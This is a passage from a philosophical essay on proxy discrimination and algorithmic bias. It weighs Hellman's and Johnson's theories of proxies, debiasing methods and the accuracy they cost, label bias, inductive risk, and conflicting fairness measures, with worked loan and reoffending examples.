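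Almost nothing in machine learning counts as a proxy under the intention test, because programmers rarely tell a program to look for a substitute for race. The test therefore doesn't help much with the Proxy Problem, which arises when nobody wants the substitution.

Hellman argues that the statistical test misses unintentional redlining, because zip codes also reflect wealth and income and so would still predict repayment after controlling for race. Her objection succeeds only against a test that requires a feature's predictive power to come entirely from its correlation with the protected attribute, which is how she reads Prince and Schwarcz. They actually require that it come "at least in part" from that correlation, so a zip code can count as a proxy if some of its usefulness comes from race and the rest from wealth. Whether it does depends on what else the bank knows, since race might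 not improve a prediction that already uses good data on wealth and income.

### Hellman's objections to Johnson

Johnson's theory accounts for redlining well, because discrimination plausibly explains why zip codes divide people by race. Hellman objects that the theory fails for the support group. People with a genetic disease would seek one another's company even in a society that had never discriminated against them. Past discrimination therefore does not explain who belongs to the group, yet membership seems to be a clear example of a proxy for genetic risk.

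A possible reply, which is not Johnson's own, draws on her talk abstract. *The Hard Proxy Problem* (Johnson 2024) describes two ways an algorithm can reason with proxies. Either the proxies are themselves about the protected group, or the algorithm explicitly represents the protected attribute, in which case proxy discrimination is just ordinary discrimination. If the insurer's program has combined many clues into an internal estimate of genetic risk, it falls in the second category, and no history of discrimination is necessary. This reply works only for some programs. A simple formula that adds a surcharge for membership in the group represents nothing about genes, but Hellman's intuition about the case is just as strong.

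Johnson could instead accept that the support group is not a proxy in her sense and give another reason why using it is wrong. Prince and Schwarcz do not make this reply for her, but they list purposes of antidiscrimination laws that could support it, including sharing risk across society and not deterring people from socially valuable behavior. A ban on genetic pricing can serve both purposes even if there is no past injustice to remedy. This is the more promising answer, but it implies that what should count as a proxy depends on why the law protects the attribute, which is close to Hellman's own conclusion.

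Hellman also objects to Johnson's method. Johnson presents her theory as a description of when a feature is really about a protected group, but she tests it against cases that feel "morally dubious." Hellman suspects that such intuitions are instead about whether the law or morality *should* treat a decision based on the feature like one based on the protected attribute.

Johnson defends the method in the 2025 paper. She assumes that if using a proxy feels morally dubious, the proxy must have a significant explanatory connection to the protected group, and she calls this a fallible but practical heuristic. Finding cases by one kind of evidence and explaining them by another is acceptable in principle. Doctors, for example, identify many diseases through patients' complaints and then define them by their causes. But the support group case is a problem for this defense, because it also feels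 dubious and the theory excludes it. Johnson could treat that intuition as one of the heuristic's errors, but she would then need an independent reason to trust the intuition about redlining more.

Hellman thinks there is no such reason, because people use "proxy" for statistical, historical and intentional connections alike. Tschantz similarly finds that proxy discrimination involves many relationships, no subset of which is clearly necessary and sufficient. He suggests that research on precisely defining and eliminating it may misuse the concept. If they are right, Johnson has described one important kind of proxy, but not the only kind. Her account would then be enough to explain how past injustice persists in a program's decisions, but not to set a rule about which features to ban.

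Hellman instead asks what discrimination is and why certain attributes deserve protection. One dispute is whether an attribute must be the decision-maker's own reason for the decision or only a cause of it. She describes an employer who consciously rejects race as a factor but unconsciously perceives a Black candidate as less qualified. He discriminates by race only on the second view. Hellman adopts that view, and it is the only one of the two on which people with implicit biases or programs trained without data on race can count as discriminating.

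Hellman also holds that law and morality protect race and sex because treating people unequally on those grounds tends to demean them. So a feature is a relevant proxy if using it causes unequal treatment and expresses much the same thing as using the protected attribute. A program that marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, easily qualifies. Zip code is a closer case, but it qualifies because people associate lending by neighborhood with racial exclusion. Hellman's theory depends on whether the history of exclusion is socially salient, whereas Johnson's depends on the history itself.

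The choice of theory also matters outside machine learning. Since the Supreme Court ended racial preferences in university admissions in 2023, some universities have considered favoring applicants whose parents did not graduate from college, partly to admit more Black and Latino students. A July 2025 US Justice Department memorandum treats neutral criteria as unlawful proxies if they are intended to advantage people by race. Hellman disagrees about this preference because it demeans nobody. Applying Johnson's test would mean disregarding the university's intention and asking whether past discrimination explains which applicants benefit.

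## Debiasing and its cost in accuracy

### Making a proxy useless

Hiding a protected attribute leaves its proxies in place, so Johnson considers a different remedy, changing the data, or the society they describe, until the proxy no longer predicts the outcome. Her example is a program that decides whether someone is a worthy presidential candidate based on skin tone and how far the person dresses in a stereotypically feminine way, which are imperfect proxies for race and gender. The training examples are all the people who have ever run for president. Given the history of US elections, a newcomer who dresses in a feminine way resembles the examples labeled "not worthy," so the program gives the newcomer the same label.

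Johnson then adds counter-stereotypical examples: people who dress in a feminine way and carry the label "worthy." If the program classifies each person by the five nearest neighbors, three such examples among them are enough to reverse the result. With enough of these examples across the graph, the program still has feminine dress as a proxy, but using it no longer improves its predictions.

Johnson hopes that something similar could work in people. For evidence, she cites a 2019 review by the philosopher Nick Byrd of studies that used counter-stereotypical training. Her model gives a reason to doubt that brief training would have lasting effects. If a person judges others by their similarity to remembered individuals, a short exercise adds only a few examples to those gathered over a lifetime, and daily life keeps adding stereotypical ones. Even successful training would not show what form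 the bias-construct takes, since it might have weakened a stored stereotype instead of adding examples.

The remedy is also circular when it means changing society. Electing more women and people of color would supply the missing examples, but voters have elected so few partly because of the biases those examples are supposed to correct. Johnson concludes only that representation matters and that reducing bias requires changing both individuals and social structures. Engineers are in a better position than voters because they can change a training set without first changing who gets elected.

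### What altered data do to accuracy

*Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested three ways of altering data on a set of 736 politicians. A program predicted each politician's party from their tweets, and gender was the protected attribute. The researchers measured fairness as the ratio between the rates at which men and women received the outcome defined as positive. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and a ratio below 0.8 is commonly treated as discrimination. Without correction, the ratio was 0.52 and balanced accuracy, which averages the program's accuracy on the two parties, was 0.84.

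One method resampled the politicians, another gave some of them more weight in training, and a third edited the features to make their distributions more similar for men and women. When the methods used the politicians' true genders, the ratio rose to between 0.84 and 0.91, while balanced accuracy fell only to about 0.83. The test set contained about 147 politicians, so a difference of one percentage point amounts to one or two people. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a small loss in accuracy from none, but it is evidence against the idea that large gains in fairness always require large losses in accuracy.

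Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, compared several methods on two larger datasets. The first has 45,221 records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. The second has 11,750 criminal records from the COMPAS investigation, and the task is to predict whether a person reoffended, with race as the protected attribute. The "gap" below is the largest difference between groups in true positive or false positive rate, in percentage points.

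| Method | Accuracy (income) | Gap (income) | Accuracy (reoffending) | Gap (reoffending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.6% | 4.6 | 68.1% | 24.2 |
| Remove related features | 80.1% | 12.4 | 59.5% | 20.5 |
| Add synthetic examples | 56.0% | 14.1 | 60.1% | 20.3 |
| Constrain the model using the true attribute | 84.5% | 4.0 | 67.4% | 15.4 |

Removing the features related to the protected attribute reduced accuracy substantially, and on the income data it nearly tripled the gap. Constraining the model lowered accuracy by about one point and narrowed the gap on both datasets. Adding synthetic examples, the method most like Johnson's remedy, resulted in poor accuracy, so the good results for the politicians do not extend to every way of rebalancing data.

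### The hiring committee and the bank

Johnson presents avoiding proxies as a dilemma. In Johnson's example, a philosophy department knows that bias has helped keep women out of the field, so its hiring committee anonymizes applications and relies on seemingly objective criteria such as publication rate. But women write only 14–16% of published philosophy papers, according to a study Johnson cites, though they make up about 25% of philosophy faculty. This means roughly half as many papers per woman as per man. Publication rate is therefore a proxy for gender and puts women at a disadvantage. If the committee ignores publication rate, however, it loses information about who is likely to succeed by traditional academic standards. Johnson doubts that any other criterion would avoid the problem.

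These figures describe the whole profession, but a committee often compares applicants at a similar career stage, so they do not show how large the disadvantage would be in a particular search. This does not undermine Johnson's general argument that, because oppression has shaped the social world so deeply, a procedure is likely to be less accurate the more it avoids proxies.

The earlier loan example shows the size of such a trade-off. Groups A and B have 100 members each, and 90 members of A and 60 of B would repay a loan. Most of A live in North, most of B live in South, and the bank has 100 loans to give.

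| What the bank knows | Loans to A | Loans to B | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| District only | 80 | 20 | 84 |
| Neither | 50 | 50 | 75 |

Hiding the group reduces the number of repaid loans by six, and hiding the district as well reduces it by another nine. Each step also divides the loans more equally. But the bank has to choose between accuracy and equality only because it knows so little. If it could tell exactly who would repay, all 100 loans would be repaid, and on average 60 would go to A and 40 to B. That is both more accurate and more equal than using the district. Johnson's dilemma therefore applies to a fixed set of features, and collecting better ones can sometimes ease it.

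### When the record is wrong

The dilemma also assumes that the program ought to predict the recorded outcome. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias: Senses, Sources, Solutions*, describe "label bias," which arises when the procedure for measuring an outcome is biased, as with the prejudiced labels in Johnson's age example. A university risks the same bias if it measures student success partly by teachers' informal assessments.

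Label bias can reverse the trade-off. Suppose the bank's South branch has been recording late payments as defaults, so its records show that 66 of 100 residents would repay when 88 actually would. A bank that lends only in North gets 84 loans repaid. If it ignores the district and lends at random, it gets 86. But its records would show repayments falling from 84 to 75, and the bank would conclude that fairness had reduced repayments by nine.

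The same problem limits the reoffending results above. Lin and Booth measured accuracy against criminal records, which may reflect unequal policing, so a lower score does not necessarily mean the program is worse at predicting who commits crimes. Dropping a proxy does not guarantee better predictions either, because the program will use its remaining features to predict the same skewed records.

Johnson anticipates part of this objection. In a note on the hiring committee, she says that standards for tenure contain preconceptions that often track structural inequalities, so being "accurate" by those standards means agreeing with those preconceptions. A committee could instead count contributions to diversity, but that standard would have its own moral and political preconceptions. She also credits a referee with the point that a committee probably has to choose between inclusivity and excellence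 only if it conceives of excellence too narrowly. On this view, the committee has to decide what it means by a good philosopher before it can know how much accuracy it would lose by ignoring publications.

### Inductive risk

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), Johnson goes further and argues that the programs people use for real decisions cannot be free of social and ethical values even in principle. One of her arguments concerns inductive risk, the risk of error in any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure scientists should be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Johnson applies this to a program that recognizes human shapes. Accuracy of 75% would be tolerable for switching on office lights but not for stopping a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians.

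A short calculation shows where the value judgment enters. Suppose a court considers wrongly detaining someone *c* times as bad as wrongly releasing someone who reoffends. If a defendant's probability of reoffending is *p*, the expected cost of detention is *c*(1 − *p*) and the expected cost of release is *p*. Detention is the better choice only if:

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If wrongful detention is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75%. Data on reoffending can help estimate *p*, but they can't determine *c*.

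Defenders of value-free science reply that a program could report only the probability *p* and leave the decision to a judge. COMPAS, for example, gives risk scores, and its manual leaves the later steps to practitioners. Johnson answers that such scores influence judges, and that most programs classify people instead of only estimating probabilities. She concedes that a program restricted to probabilities might escape the argument from inductive risk, but it would have few uses.

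Her other argument is that even apparently scientific virtues such as simplicity can carry social values. US regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had ignored average sex differences in metabolism. Two decades later, researchers found that women had been taking nearly twice as much as they should. Johnson blames a preference for simplicity that treated men's bodies as the standard. This example is less decisive than the detention example, because the dose was also wrong by ordinary medical standards and better evidence was enough to expose the error.

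Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), finds some of Johnson's reasoning too quick. He argues that textbooks give theoretical reasons for preferring one learning algorithm to another, and that those reasons do not become social values just because data underdetermine conclusions. But he agrees that non-epistemic value judgments inevitably enter when engineers put such reasons into practice. This more limited conclusion is enough to support Johnson's reply about the hiring committee, which requires only that someone must choose the standard of success.

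### The conflict between measures of fairness

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that measures of fairness can conflict with one another, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved a related result. These results are easy to confuse with the conflict between removing proxies and preserving accuracy.

Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 40 of 100 in another. A program flags 50 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 40 in the second, of whom 24 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who will reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 non-reoffenders in the first group, or 40%, and 16 of the 60 in the second, or 27%.

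This follows from the definitions. If *b* is the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, and *t* the share of reoffenders whom the program flags, the false positive rate is:

*b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

When *v* and *t* are the same in both groups but *b* differs, the false positive rates must also differ unless the program produces no false positives.

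This calculation does not depend on which features the program uses, so removing proxies does not resolve the conflict between the fairness measures. When the bank lends at random, it gives up accuracy and uses no proxies, and people who would repay have the same 50% chance of a loan in both groups. But 90% of its loans to A are repaid and only 60% of its loans to B, so a loan is still a better sign of repayment in A than in B.

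Johnson connects the choice between these measures to inductive risk, because people on both sides are weighing the harm that mistakes do. Those who prioritize equal false positive rates argue that wrongly labeling black defendants dangerous does especially serious harm. Defenders of risk scores reply that judges might make more biased decisions without them.

### Using the protected attribute openly

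In another note, Johnson agrees with a referee that the dilemma may count against trying to ignore race. A program could instead use race explicitly to counterbalance proxies for race. Here she follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that ending racial injustice requires color-conscious policies. Johnson leaves the details for later work.

A variation on the loan example shows the advantage. Suppose the bank has payment records instead of districts. Everyone with a good record would repay, and so would half of those with a poor one. In A, 80 people have good records, and in B, 20 do, so the repayment rates are still 90% in A and 60% in B.

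| What the bank does | Loans to A | Loans to B | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses records only | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Ignores records and group | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Uses both to divide loans equally | 50 | 50 | 85 |

In the last row, the bank lends to 50 people in A with good records, all 20 in B with good records, and 30 others in B, of whom 15 repay. This achieves the same equality as the lottery with ten more repayments because the bank still uses the information in the records. Lin and Booth's results follow this pattern, since constraining the model with the true attribute reduced accuracy much less than removing related features did.

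Open correction requires reliable information about group membership. In the study of politicians, when the researchers replaced true gender with guesses that had a balanced accuracy of 72–77%, the three data-altering methods raised the fairness ratio only to about 0.7. Open correction may also be unlawful. Kassam and Marino (2022), in *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination*, note that US constitutional law restricts the government's power to classify people by race, which a court would be doing if it corrected risk scores this way.

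### Judging algorithms by their social impact

Kassam and Marino think that equalizing a statistical measure is the wrong goal. They start from structural theories of racism, on which an action is racist if it helps maintain a racial hierarchy, regardless of intent. So they count the use of an algorithm as racial discrimination when it harms marginalized groups in a way that deepens that hierarchy. A hiring program that is equally accurate for every group could still discriminate in this sense, because it might accurately predict that employers will promote fewer Black employees.

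For criminal justice, they adopt a proposal by the legal scholar Aziz Huq. Wrongful imprisonment harms families and neighborhoods as well as the person imprisoned, and Huq argues that these wider harms are greater in Black communities. For some crimes, the risk threshold for Black suspects should therefore be higher. Under the earlier formula, if wrongful detention is three times as bad as wrongful release for one group and four times as bad for another, the thresholds are 75% and 80%.

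The proposal draws attention to what happens to people after a prediction, which no error rate measures. But it is hard to apply, because someone has to estimate the wider harms of detention and compare them with the harm from crimes it would have prevented, which may fall on the same communities. Two defendants with the same risk could also receive different treatment because of their race. Kassam and Marino accept this consequence, but many courts would not.

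### What "no purely algorithmic solution" means

Johnson concludes from the dilemma that algorithmic bias has no purely algorithmic solution. On a strong reading, this means that no change to a program or its data can substantially reduce bias without an unacceptable loss of accuracy, so only social change can help. The experiments contradict this as a general claim, since some methods narrowed the gaps between groups while lowering accuracy by about one percentage point. Stinson's examples of bias caused by an algorithm's design also suggest that redesign can sometimes remove it.

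On a weaker reading, no algorithm can determine what counts as a solution. People have to choose the outcome to predict, the groups to compare, the measure of fairness and how much weight to give different mistakes. The arguments about skewed records, inductive risk and conflicting fairness measures all support this reading. Johnson expresses a similar idea in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* with the slogan "there can be no algorithm for building algorithms."

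One of Johnson's examples is a method by Johndrow and Lum that gives black and white defendants the same distribution of predicted risk. They chose this goal partly because rearrest records encode bias against black people, and they leave it to policymakers and ethicists to evaluate the goal. Johnson approves of making the value judgment explicit but doubts that the same goal suits every group. Women commit fewer crimes than men, so giving both sexes the same distribution would misrepresent the risk for at least one of them. Since the method can equalize predictions for any two groups, people have to decide which groups to use it for.
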